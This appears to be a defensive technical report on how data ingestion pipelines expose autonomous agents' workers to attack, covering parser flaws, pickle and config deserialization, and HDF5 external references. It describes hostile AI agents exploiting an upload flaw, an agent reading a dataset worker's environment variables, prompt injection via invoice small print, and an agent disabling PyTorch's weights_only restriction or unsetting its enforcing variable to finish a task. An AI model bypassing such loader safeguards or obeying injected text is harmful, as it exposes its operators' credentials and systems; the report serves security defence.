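# Data ingestion and preprocessing pipelines as an attack surface for autonomous agents

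## How untrusted data reaches an agent's worker

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a file reader. Much of the data it works on comes from strangers, in email attachments, web pages, archives and log files. Before this data reaches the model, ordinary software has to fetch, unpack and parse it, then convert it into text or images. This chain of programs is called an ingestion pipeline, and a worker is the machine, container or process that runs one job in the chain.

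Parsers, which turn the bytes of a file into structured data, have a long record of security flaws. They must handle whatever bytes arrive, and a mistake in one can let a file's author crash the program, read other files on the machine or, at worst, run instructions there with the program's permissions (code execution). Parsers that process outsiders' files are part of a system's attack surface, which is all the code that an outsider's input can reach. An agent's worker raises the risk because it opens files all day with nobody watching and often holds passwords, access tokens or keys to other systems.

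### One invoice through seven stages

Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a commercial agent in the accounting software Business Central that monitors a mailbox, extracts data from PDF invoices, matches vendors and drafts purchase documents for a person to review. Suppose a company has built its own version and runs all of it in one container, which is the simplest and least careful design. A supplier then emails the agent a PDF invoice.

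The *fetch* stage comes first, before any model processes the message. A mail library running in a background process logs in to the mailbox with its password or token and downloads the message. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes a similar component, a dispatcher that runs as a background task, imports every PDF it finds as a separate entry and triggers the agent, which handles each entry as a distinct task.

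The mail library *unpacks* the message by decoding the attachment and saving it. If the supplier sent a ZIP archive, an archive library writes the contents to disk, normally in the same process and with the same token in memory. This step adds permission to write files under names that the supplier chose. Unpacking also happens inside the PDF, which contains compressed streams, fonts, images and sometimes whole other files.

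The *parse* stage runs a PDF library, plus an optical character recognition (OCR) engine if the invoice is a scan. Many such libraries are C or C++ code loaded into the process running the job, which gives them access to the job's memory and environment variables, including the mailbox token, the model's API key and the database password. Business Central instead sends the PDF to Azure Document Intelligence, Microsoft's OCR service, according to Gestisoft, a consultancy that configures the product for clients. A flaw in that engine would put the service's machines and secrets at risk, rather than the job's.

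Next, the extracted fields pass from one program to another, commonly through a queue or a cache. The receiving program must *deserialize* them (rebuild program objects from stored bytes), and it does this while holding the credentials for the queue and the database. A plain format such as JSON produces only plain data such as text, numbers and lists, but other formats can specify code to run during deserialization. The supplier's PDF does not normally pass through this step as a file, so the supplier can attack it only by influencing the stored bytes, or by sending a file in one of the riskier formats if the agent accepts them. The OCR engine's own model file is also deserialized when the engine starts.

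Models that can read images do better with a picture of the page, so the worker will also *render* it. Rendering uses font interpreters and image decoders, again mostly native code, and often runs them through a command-line tool in a child process. The child inherits its parent's environment variables by default, including keys, so the separate process gives less protection than it appears to. The company could instead leave this work to the model's provider. For example, when a user sends a PDF to Claude, Anthropic converts each page into an image, extracts the text and gives the model both.

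The *hand-over to the model* takes little code. A client library combines the text and images with the agent's instructions and sends them to the model using the provider's key. From this point, the supplier's text is in the same context as the company's.

Finally, the agent can act through tool calls made from the model's output. The tool code runs with the accounting system's credentials. Microsoft says that an administrator gives its agent predefined permissions and a role that controls which parts of the product it can use. Depending on the settings and the agent's confidence, a human supervisor can check or change the draft before the agent turns it into a purchase invoice. A home-made agent may have broader permissions, possibly including the right to release payments.

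### When a flaw is reachable

A worker has a lot of code installed, some of it with known flaws, but whoever supplies the data can't exploit most of them. A flaw is reachable when an outsider controls the data, the flawed code processes it, and no earlier step removes what triggers the flaw.

Guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) supports these conditions. A VEX document is a security advisory in which a supplier or another party states whether a known vulnerability affects a product. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), produced by a working group, lists five grounds for answering "not affected": the component is absent, the flawed code is absent from the component, the code never executes, an adversary cannot control it, or built-in protections already block the attack. The first three are equivalent for a file's author because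 the flawed code never runs in any of them, so the five grounds reduce to the three conditions. In one of CISA's examples, applications that used the OpenSSL encryption library only to generate random numbers were never vulnerable to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, even though the flawed code was installed.

A supplier who sends a PDF invoice controls every byte of it, but can exploit a flaw in how a PDF library handles embedded fonts only if the worker's job causes the flawed code to run. A renderer has to interpret the fonts, while a script that counts pages may never process them. An earlier step that rebuilds the document without its fonts would remove the trigger.

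Microsoft recommends a shared mailbox for the accounts team and points out that if vendors do not have the agent's address, employees are the first to review invoices for fraud. This is a sensible defense against fake bills, but a supplier can still reach the font flaw, because forwarding a PDF does not change its bytes and nobody can see a malformed font table by looking at an invoice. Under the same guidance, the agent processes only emails with PDF attachments, which keeps suppliers from reaching the parsers for other attachment types.

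A finding of "not affected" is only an assertion by whoever wrote the document, and CISA leaves attacks that chain several flaws out of scope. CISA also warns against assuming a single path of execution, since an attacker may be able to divert execution.

How much harm follows depends on what the worker can access. Suppose the font flaw allows code execution. In the one-container design, the supplier can read the company's mail, query its database and use the agent's accounting role. In a container with no network connection, no keys and one PDF, the supplier can access only their own invoice. The flaw is equally reachable in both designs. CISA somewhat blurs the distinction between reachability and harm by counting sandboxing, which limits what a program can touch even after an attacker controls it, among the built-in protections that make a product "not affected". For an ingestion pipeline,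 it makes more sense to assess the two separately, because flawed code in a sandbox still processes the outsider's data.

### Files travel both ways

In the invoice example, an outsider's file passes through an agent, and the worker at risk belongs to the agent's owner. An agent can also submit a file to a third party's pipeline, which puts that party's worker at risk even though the party may have no agents. Any service that accepts uploads is exposed in this way, including dataset hosts such as Hugging Face, whose dataset workers were breached in July 2026.

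Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that in September 2026 an attacker directed several AI agents to get command-line (shell) access to servers at East Asian universities. Most of the campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database without success and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server, none of which worked. A third target ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. A field in its upload feature had a previously unreported path traversal flaw, which lets an outsider use a file name to read or write files outside the intended directory. The agents went from mapping the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and eventually gained full administrative control.

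Amazon knows this because the attacker left the agents' control server, including prompts and output, open to the internet. One campaign is not enough to establish a success rate. Still, the password attack and the prolonged attack on the database failed, while the attack on an ordinary upload form succeeded in minutes. The owner of such a form cannot assume that the sender is well-intentioned, or is a person with limited patience.

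### What changes when an agent picks the parser

A conventional invoice pipeline calls the parsers that its programmer chose, so someone can list them, keep them up to date and worry less about the other software on the disk. VEX guidance relies on knowing which code runs, because it allows a product to be marked as not affected by a vulnerability when the vulnerable code is outside the execution path. CISA gives the example of operating system utilities that a container image includes but the application never uses. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* documentation applies the same justification to code that nothing calls in the image's "runtime configuration".

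An agent with a shell has no such fixed configuration. If the PDF library rejects the supplier's file, the agent may try a second library, then an office suite, then an image converter, and if none is present it may install one. Each attempt runs different code on the same bytes. The exposed code is therefore every parser on the worker plus every parser the worker can download, which nobody can list in advance. The supplier can also influence which parser the agent tries next, through the file's format or a defect that makes the usual library fail. A "not affected" statement that was correct for a worker image running a fixed application can be wrong when an agent uses the same image.

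Agents differ from ordinary programs here only in degree. Many ordinary programs also detect a file's type and choose a parser at run time, but they choose from a table someone wrote in advance. An agent whose only file tool reads PDFs exposes no more parsing code than a script that does the same. The exposure grows as the tools become more general, and it is greatest with a shell, the most general tool.

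### Flawed code and prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a model treats text in its input data as instructions. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) say the cause is "attribution confusion", meaning that the agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions inside the content it reads. For example, the small print on an invoice might include an instruction to change the supplier's bank details. If the agent obeys, no program has malfunctioned, because the PDF library extracted the text correctly and the accounting tool carried out a valid request.

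Input that exploits a code flaw makes the program misbehave before the model reads it, so even a model with perfect judgement would offer no protection. With prompt injection, an attacker can do only what the agent's tools allow, whereas code execution in the parser lets them do anything the worker process may do, including things for which the agent has no tool. Administrators can normally fix a library flaw by installing a corrected version. Prompt injection has no such fix, so defences have to address how the agent treats what it reads.

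Attackers can combine prompt injection with parser flaws. Text in a web page or a log may lead an agent to open a file with a parser it would not otherwise have used, which makes a flaw in that parser reachable.

### What the public records can show

Most public knowledge about flaws in parsers comes from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records. Each record gives one publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, a description and at least one reference. Software vendors, open-source projects and other bodies that serve as numbering authorities assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). A record means that the authority had reasonable evidence of a weakness that someone could exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A vulnerability can have a record even if nobody has exploited it, and authorities should assign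 numbers whether or not a fix exists.

Counting CVEs is a poor way to compare pipelines. When several products are vulnerable because they share the same code, the rules allow one number for all of them, so a flaw in a PDF library embedded in a hundred products still counts once. The authorities should not assign numbers for products that were never publicly available, so the script that connects the parts of the company's invoice pipeline will have no public record, even though it may be the worst code there. A popular library that many researchers examine also collects more records than an obscure one that nobody has audited. CVE histories are better evidence of which classes of flaw recur in a given kind of component.

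Many records also have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 4.0, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 rank as high and scores of 9.0 or more as critical. People usually quote the base score, which "Measures Severity, not Risk", according to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit organization that owns the system. The base score reflects the innate characteristics of the flaw and leaves out any particular company's worker, keys and network. It can be too low for an ingestion pipeline, because scorers often assume that a person must be persuaded to open the malicious file, whereas an accounts agent opens every file it receives. It can also be too high, because a critical flaw in a parser that no invoice can reach is harmless to that pipeline. Each organization can adjust for its own circumstances with CVSS's "environmental" metrics, which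 it has to fill in itself.

The source of a score also needs checking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to CVE records. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, when a vendor publishes no details about a flaw, the database's analysts assume the worst case and rate it 10.0, so a top score can reflect missing details more than severity. The analysts used to score every record, but submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would add details only to priority cases. It also stopped routinely adding its own score when the numbering authority had already supplied one. Many recent scores therefore come from the vendor alone, and the lack of a NIST score does not mean that a flaw is mild.

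Evidence of real attacks comes from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each entry to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on honeypots (decoy systems set up to be attacked), but scanning, security research and published demonstration code do not. Federal civilian agencies must address each entry by a deadline. CISA gave them three days for the MONAI Label flaw, from 23 to 26 November 2026.

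CISA's KEV catalogue is small compared with the full set of CVE records. It had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. CISA added 324 entries in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 by the same point in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). The catalogue now includes flaws in software from AI and data pipelines. In September, eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported a batch that included flaws in LiteLLM, a gateway to language models; Kestra, which schedules data workflows; and Starlette, a Python web framework.

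An entry in CISA's catalog is strong evidence that attackers have tried to use a flaw somewhere, but a missing entry is weak evidence of safety because someone has to notice and report an attack before CISA can list the flaw. Flaws in a company's private pipeline code cannot appear because they have no CVE number.

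## Deserialization: when loading a file runs code

Some file formats store an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call functions on the machine that deserializes the file. Anyone who writes such a file can run code on the worker that opens it, even if the loader has no bugs. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, which is still used to save many AI models.

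### A pickle file is a program

A pickle file is a list of instructions (opcodes) that an interpreter inside Python carries out in order. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the interpreter keeps a stack of values, and each opcode takes its inputs from the stack or the file and puts its result back on the stack. Most opcodes create or arrange numbers, text and lists. A few import a function or class by name from any Python module on the machine, and others call it with arguments from the file. When the instructions end, the value on top of the stack is the loaded object.

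Pickle needs these calls because plain data is not enough to rebuild some objects. A class can define a method that returns a function and its arguments. Python writes both into the file when it saves an object of that class, and calls the function when it loads the file. In an example from Kellas and colleagues, the pickle of an object that holds a model's weights contains only the name of a weights file and the name of a function that reads it. A malicious pickle uses the same opcodes with a different function, such as one that runs shell commands. Because the call happens during loading, a program that inspects the finished object can't prevent it.

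Python's documentation warns that the pickle module "is not secure" and that users should load only data they trust. In the bug report *Security review of pickle/marshal docs*, the Python developer Tim Peters wrote in 2003 that Python had "stopped pretending that pickles are secure by default". Peters added that every import in the loader goes through a single method, which a programmer can replace with a stricter one. Restricted loaders still work this way, controlling imports so that the file can call only what the loader allows.

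Loading files in other formats can also run code. YAML, a text format common in configuration files, lets a file attach a type name to a value, and an unrestricted YAML loader in Python will build whatever object the file names. A safe loader, such as PyYAML's `safe_load`, builds only basic values such as text, numbers, lists and dictionaries. Some Java libraries also create an object of whatever class the data names while reading it. The attacker cannot add new code this way, but a large application has thousands of classes installed, and a few of them do something harmful when a loader creates them or sets their fields.

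*CWE-502*, a secure-coding guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), advises programmers to use pickle only where no text-based alternative exists. Switching to a text format helps only if the loader also prevents the file from specifying which classes to instantiate.

### How common pickle models are

An agent asked to try out a model will usually download it from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. Kellas and colleagues tracked the file formats in repositories there with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle file, and users downloaded those about 2.1 billion times a month. The download count overstates how often anyone loaded a pickle, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were of repositories that also offered the weights in the safer safetensors format. Repositories with only pickle models still accounted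 for more than 400 million.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower share, 9.3%, among 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Pickle may well be in decline, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier one covers repositories of any age and relies on file extensions. The later one covers only new repositories and includes checks on whether doubtful files really needed pickle. Old models also stay online. The most popular pickle file in the newer sample came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

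### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, saves them with pickle by default. Since version 1.13, its loading function, `torch.load`, has had a `weights_only` option, which replaces Python's pickle interpreter with a stricter one. The option is meant for loading a "state dict", a dictionary that maps the name of each model parameter to a tensor (an array of numbers).

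According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the stricter interpreter uses a fixed table to look up the functions and classes that a file names, rather than searching the machine for them. The table holds tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors and a couple of standard containers, and users can add classes they trust. The interpreter also limits what the file can change. For instance, the opcodes that append items work only on lists.

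PyTorch made the option the default in version 2.6. *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement by mikaylagawarecki, cited a ByteDance intern as an example of the danger. The intern had attacked large training runs by planting code in checkpoints, the snapshots of a model that a training program saves. The announcement also warned that files containing whole model objects, rather than state dicts, would no longer load unless users changed their settings.

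Because of this limit, the restricted loader rejects many existing files. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model the loader would reject. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the restriction off. Flair, a text analysis library, does so inside its loading function, so someone who follows its documentation loads models in the unsafe mode without choosing to.

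When the restricted loader refuses a file, an agent may turn the restriction off and try again. According to the error message, which PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* reproduces, loading will likely succeed with `weights_only` turned off, but this can run arbitrary code and should be done only with files from a trusted source. A person may stop to think about the source, but an agent with a shell receives the message as the output of a failed command, and the quickest way to complete its task is to retry with `weights_only` off. An administrator can set an environment variable that forces the restricted mode on every call, even those that turn `weights_only` off. This prevents careless retries, although an agent that controls its own shell could unset the variable.

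### Two ways past the restriction

In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file can run code even when it is loaded with `weights_only` on, an option that PyTorch's documentation had for years treated as safe. The advisory *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), listed in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, disclosed the flaw in April 2025. PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.3.

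There are two accounts of the cause. Ji'an Zhou, the Alibaba Cloud security engineer who found the flaw, presented it with a colleague at the DEF CON conference. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, say that the restricted mode also accepted TorchScript archives, which store a model together with its program. Alexander Lent, commenting on a Red Hat bug report by Hanwate (2025), *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch*, instead blames an old tar-based file format that PyTorch could not load safely. The two accounts are compatible, since the PyTorch 2.6.0 source code refuses both kinds of file when `weights_only` is on. In both, `torch.load` supported several formats, and the restriction did not cover all of them.

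The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted interpreter itself. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), which also credits Zhou, the interpreter did not properly check some opcodes or whether a file's declared amount of data matched the actual amount. A malicious checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The advisory rates the flaw 8.8, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. CISA's assessment of 30 January 2026, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) reproduces, lists no known exploitation.

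A stricter table of permitted functions would not have stopped this second attack, because the file did not need to call a forbidden function. PyTorch's documentation now says that memory corruption "might still be possible" in the restricted mode, although the developers try to prevent it. It also says that the mode does not protect against files designed to crash or stall the program, and that a file can load without error and still produce objects that corrupt memory when later code uses them.

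Both attacks begin when a program calls `torch.load` on a malicious file, but only the 2026 score is based on the assumption that a person has to act. The 8.8 score therefore somewhat understates the severity of the second flaw for a worker that loads files automatically.

### When the calling program is at fault

PyTorch's *Security Policy* does not count the risks of untrusted models as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. If a program loads an untrusted file in the unsafe mode, any CVE number therefore goes to that program. One example is CVE-2025-23298, which affects Transformers4Rec, a recommendation-system library in NVIDIA's Merlin software. Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, found that the library's function for restoring checkpoints called `torch.load` with no safety options. A malicious checkpoint could therefore run code with the process's privileges, which in production may be full administrative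 rights.

Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, where Girnus works, reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025, and the advisory followed in August. NVIDIA's patch restricts loading to approved classes. Girnus considers the flaw especially dangerous in automated pipelines that load models without human review. An agent's worker loads models this way.

A call that sets no safety options is also hard to judge from the program's code alone, because it uses the unsafe mode on PyTorch 2.5 and the restricted mode on 2.6. An agent that installs an older PyTorch to get a program working can therefore bring the danger back without changing the program's code.

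### Pickle inside a PDF reader

Blocking model files does not remove the risk, because ordinary parsers also deserialize data. The pdfminer.six library extracts text from PDFs, so it suits the parse stage of the invoice pipeline. The library comes with pickle files that store its character maps, the tables that turn character codes in a PDF into readable text. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-64512*, a malicious PDF could make the library load a pickle file from a different directory, and any code in that file would run as the library processed the PDF. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64512*, an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 8.6.

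The attacker has to put the second file where the worker can read it, so a PDF alone may do nothing. This requirement is a weak safeguard if the worker saves every attachment and unpacks every archive into shared storage. Giving each job its own empty directory strengthens it.

Version 20251107 of the library was supposed to fix the flaw, but Debian's *CVE-2025-64512* notes that the fix was incomplete. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-70559* (2026) covers the remaining problem and lists all versions before 20251230 as affected. An administrator who checked only the first advisory would have stopped updating while the library was still vulnerable.

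Data files can carry the same risk. Apache Parquet is a common format for large tables in AI datasets. CVE-2025-30065, a flaw in the Avro module of Parquet's Java library, meant that a malicious schema (the part of the file that describes its columns) could cause code to run when a program read the file. Few people would expect a table of training examples to run code, and agents that analyse data open such tables routinely.

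CVE-2025-68664 is even more relevant to agents. It is a flaw in langchain-core, the central package of LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. LangChain saves objects as dictionaries with a marker that the loader uses to identify what to rebuild. Because of the flaw, the loader could treat ordinary data as one of these objects. Some saved fields come from a model's output, so text in a web page or an email could influence the model, end up in a saved field, and later be loaded as a trusted object. The attack doesn't involve pickle or require the attacker to supply a file in the vulnerable format.

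### Why scanners keep missing things

Because so many pickle models are in circulation, hubs scan them for dangerous code. A scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they name against a list. Hugging Face uses picklescan, among other scanners, and shows the results on each model's page.

A list of forbidden functions is never complete. It would have to include every harmful function in Python's standard library and in every package that might be on the loading machine, along with every harmless-looking function that can lead to one of these. An attacker needs to find only one omission. The picklescan project has a series of CVE records for such omissions, and CVE-2025-71366 is typical. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71366* (2026) reports that versions before 0.0.28 did not detect one function in PyTorch, so a file that used it could pass the scan and then run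 code. Adding that function to the list fixes this CVE but not the other omissions. Agents make the list harder to keep complete because they install packages as they work, and each new package brings functions that the list may not cover.

Lengthening the list also causes more false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions as malicious ones. Qin and colleagues found that picklescan flagged 177 of 697 harmless models (25.4%). Of 8,859 recent files with a scan result on Hugging Face, 2,998 were labeled "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 by hand and found that all of them were harmless. An agent that stopped at every warning would reject about a third of these files, but if it learned to ignore warnings, the scan would no longer protect it.

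A scanner can also misread the file. Pickle has no official specification, so its rules are whatever the existing programs do. Python includes three such programs: two loaders and a disassembler, which lists a file's instructions without running them. Picklescan and a similar tool, ModelScan, rely on the disassembler. If the disassembler interprets a file differently from the loader, the scanner can approve the file without having checked the instructions the worker will run.

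*PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) tested how often this happens. The tool generates random valid pickle files, gives each one to all three programs, and compares the errors and the final contents of memory. It found 14 discrepancies, four of which an attacker could use to get past scanners. Python's maintainers had released six fixes by the time of the paper. There could be more discrepancies, since the tool does not test malformed files and cannot prove that none remain. Researchers had already found malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited such a mismatch.

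Qin and colleagues propose a scanner, DITTO, that avoids some of these problems. It lets the real PyTorch loader find the pickle data, follows the instructions in that data without making any risky calls, and asks a language model whether the resulting behaviour looks like normal model loading. When tested on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it missed no attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless files. However, the language model reads function arguments that the attacker wrote, which creates an opening for prompt injection. The researchers assume that the attacker cannot compromise the scanner. That assumption needs testing for public hubs, where attackers can keep uploading files until one passes.

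### A custom list for each library

A restricted loader allows only the functions on a list. This is safer than a list of forbidden functions, because an omission blocks a good file instead of admitting a malicious one, but a short list can block many good files. PyTorch's list is short because it has to be safe for everyone. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to block fewer good files by creating a separate list for each machine-learning library.

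PickleBall first analyses the library's source code, starting from the class of model the user expects to load. If the class names its own function for rebuilding objects, PickleBall permits that function. Otherwise it permits the class and moves on to its subclasses and the types of its attributes, repeating this until it finds nothing new. It keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call. For the 16 libraries in the study, the import list had between 767 and 1,816 entries, and the call list had only 61 to 64.

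When a model is loaded, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the lists. If the file imports something that isn't permitted, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets models load even if they contain leftover training details that aren't needed to run them.

The researchers compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. One of the scanners, ModelTracer, loads each model and monitors what it does.

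| Defence | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 |

Both restricted loaders stopped every attack. PickleBall accepted 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and added about 2% to loading time. Most of its failures came from the YOLO family of image-recognition models, which refer to their own code by inconsistent names. For the newest YOLO version in the test, PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 models, and PyTorch's loader loaded none.

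PickleBall's perfect score against attacks calls for some caution, because none of the 84 malicious samples was written to defeat it. Scanners had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though they know of no such attack. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, because their analysis relies on a tool that cannot handle all of Python.

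To use PickleBall, someone has to know which library and class a file belongs to before loading it. This is easy in a fixed pipeline, but an agent that downloads an unfamiliar model usually gets this information from a description written by the model's author. The library also has to be trustworthy, because PickleBall uses the library's code to define normal behaviour.

### What safetensors leaves open

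Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to eliminate these instructions. A safetensors file starts with a number that gives the length of its header. The header is JSON that lists the name, numeric type, shape and position of each tensor, and it can also include a small dictionary of text notes. The rest of the file is the tensors' raw numbers.

The format has no opcodes and no way to name a function for the loader to call. The loader only reads the list and copies numbers into memory, so the attack that pickle allows by design is impossible. The loader could still have ordinary bugs, for example in checking that each tensor's position lies inside the file, but it is small enough to review thoroughly, and independent auditors have done so.

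Besides the weights, a program needs to know how to arrange them into layers, split text into tokens and process input. This information comes in separate files that Safetensors does not make safe: typically a configuration file, sometimes a chat template, and sometimes Python code that the loading library downloads and runs.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three libraries in which the configuration alone could run code. All three used Hydra, a tool from Meta that creates an object from a class name and settings in a configuration. The libraries' developers seem to have overlooked that Hydra also accepts the name of any function and calls it with whatever arguments the configuration provides, which lets a text file run code the same way a pickle file can.

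The first library was NVIDIA's NeMo, whose model files are archives containing a configuration and a file of weights. The weights are usually stored in a pickle-based PyTorch file. PyTorch's restricted loader should stop any code in that file from running, so the plain-text configuration was the easier target. The flaw, CVE-2025-23304, had existed since at least 2020, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 2.3.2. In January 2026, more than 700 models on Hugging Face were in NeMo format.

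The other two libraries, Uni2TS from Salesforce and FlexTok from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, worked only with safetensors and had the same flaw. The Uni2TS flaw is tracked as CVE-2026-22584. In FlexTok, the harmful configuration could be in the safetensors file's own metadata. Both teams fixed their code in mid-2025. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks using any of these flaws.

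As with the scanners, a list of forbidden functions is not enough on its own. Hydra's developers added one, but their documentation warns users not to rely on it alone. NVIDIA's fix instead permits only names from approved packages, then finds the object each name refers to and checks that it is of an expected kind. The second check matters because a function can have several names, and a permitted package may contain a path to a forbidden function.

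Other libraries may have the same problem. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face relied on, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Hugging Face did not flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe, so an agent told to accept only models without a warning would have accepted a malicious model in either format.

Developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for compatibility, and people who adapt a model sometimes add a pickle file of training settings to a release that had none. If a worker falls back to pickle when the safetensors file is missing or damaged, whoever controls the repository can choose which format it loads. A worker therefore gets the benefit of safetensors only if it refuses to load pickle files.

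## File formats and fetchers that reach outside the file

A file can do harm without containing any code. Some formats let a file refer to data stored elsewhere, such as in another file on the same machine or at a web address, and the program that reads the file follows the reference automatically. The program uses its own permissions rather than the sender's, so an outsider with no account on the machine can get the program to read secrets stored there. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

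These attacks often use valid files, and they do not corrupt memory. Sometimes the software is working as documented, so an administrator who installs every update can still be exposed.

### HDF5 data kept in other files

HDF5 is a file format for large arrays of numbers, common in science and also used for storing the weights of some AI models. Each array in an HDF5 file, called a dataset, has a description and raw data. A feature called external raw storage allows the raw data to stay in separate files, with only their paths kept in the HDF5 file. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, says in its post *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* that the feature dates from HDF5 1.0.0, released in November 1998 for trusted scientific workflows.

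An outsider can misuse the feature if a worker opens the outsider's file, has permission to read the other path, and returns the data where the outsider can see it. This exposes local files but does not execute code. The worker's environment variables, which Linux makes readable as a file, are an especially valuable target. An AI agent read them from a Hugging Face dataset worker this way in July 2026.

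The HDF Group's executive director, Heber (2026), responded on 31 July in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*. Heber wrote that external storage had behaved as documented and that the library had run none of the attacker's code, but that this "does not resolve the issue" because services now accept HDF5 files from strangers. Heber called for an "untrusted-file profile", a mode in which the library denies access to anything outside the file unless the application explicitly allows it.

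In August, the HDF Group objected to a talk at the Black Hat security conference that described the feature as an HDF5 vulnerability. The group argued that this label leads defenders to the wrong fix, since updating the library would not change the worker's permissions. Hugging Face fixed the problem by changing how its own dataset software handles external references.

The proposed profile doesn't exist yet. In *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, the HDF Group asks users which behaviors the profile should permit, reject or require authorization for. According to Heber and Pourmal's *HDF5 Audit Report* (2026), the maintainers of h5py, the main Python library for HDF5, considered checking each dataset for external storage. They found this possible but laborious, and h5py had no direct way to enforce a ban. They asked for controls in HDF5 itself and recommended a sandbox for untrusted files.

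A program can also list a file's external references without following them and reject the file if it finds any. Heber and Pourmal warn that the result may no longer hold if the file or a reference's target changes before the program reads the data. They recommend making the decision on the same open file that the program will read, and checking again when the library follows a reference. The check also has to cover HDF5's external links, which point to objects in other HDF5 files, and its virtual datasets, which combine data from several files into one array.

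Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, followed references to external files when it loaded a model's weights, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026). A malicious model could therefore pull in the contents of any file that the process could read. Those contents became part of the model's weights, and someone could recover them by running the model or saving it again. Keras's "safe mode" didn't prevent this because it covers only the deserialization of objects, not the loading of weights. The flaw has a severity score of 7.1, and Keras fixed it in versions 3.12.1 and 3.13.2.

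The fix did not cover virtual datasets, so a malicious model could still read other HDF5 files on the machine until versions 3.12.2 and 3.14.1, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026). Saving the model again is the more worrying route for an agent, because one that downloads a model, adapts it and publishes the result could publish data from its own worker without displaying it.

HDF5 can also load plugins, which are compiled code that decompresses data or connects to other kinds of storage. A file can require a plugin, but the application's settings determine where the library looks for it. TensorFlow 2.17.0 looked in an unsecured location. Heber and Pourmal rate this flaw, CVE-2026-2492, as high risk because a local user could plant a plugin there and gain greater privileges. HDF5 2.2.0 can reject unsigned plugins, but only if someone builds it with that option and sets up a protected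 store of trusted keys.

Blocking files with the usual HDF5 extensions is not enough to avoid the HDF5 library. Several other scientific formats use HDF5 for storage, including netCDF-4, a format for climate and weather data. GDAL, a widely used library for map data, can also read HDF5. An agent that tries one tool after another on an unfamiliar file may run HDF5 code without HDF5 appearing in its commands.

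### XML entities inside a PDF

XML, a text format for structured data, lets a document define abbreviations called entities. An external entity stands for the contents of a file or a web address. A parser that supports external entities fetches those contents and inserts them into the document. If a program accepts XML from outsiders and leaves this feature on, they can make it read local files or send requests. This attack is called XML external entity injection, or XXE.

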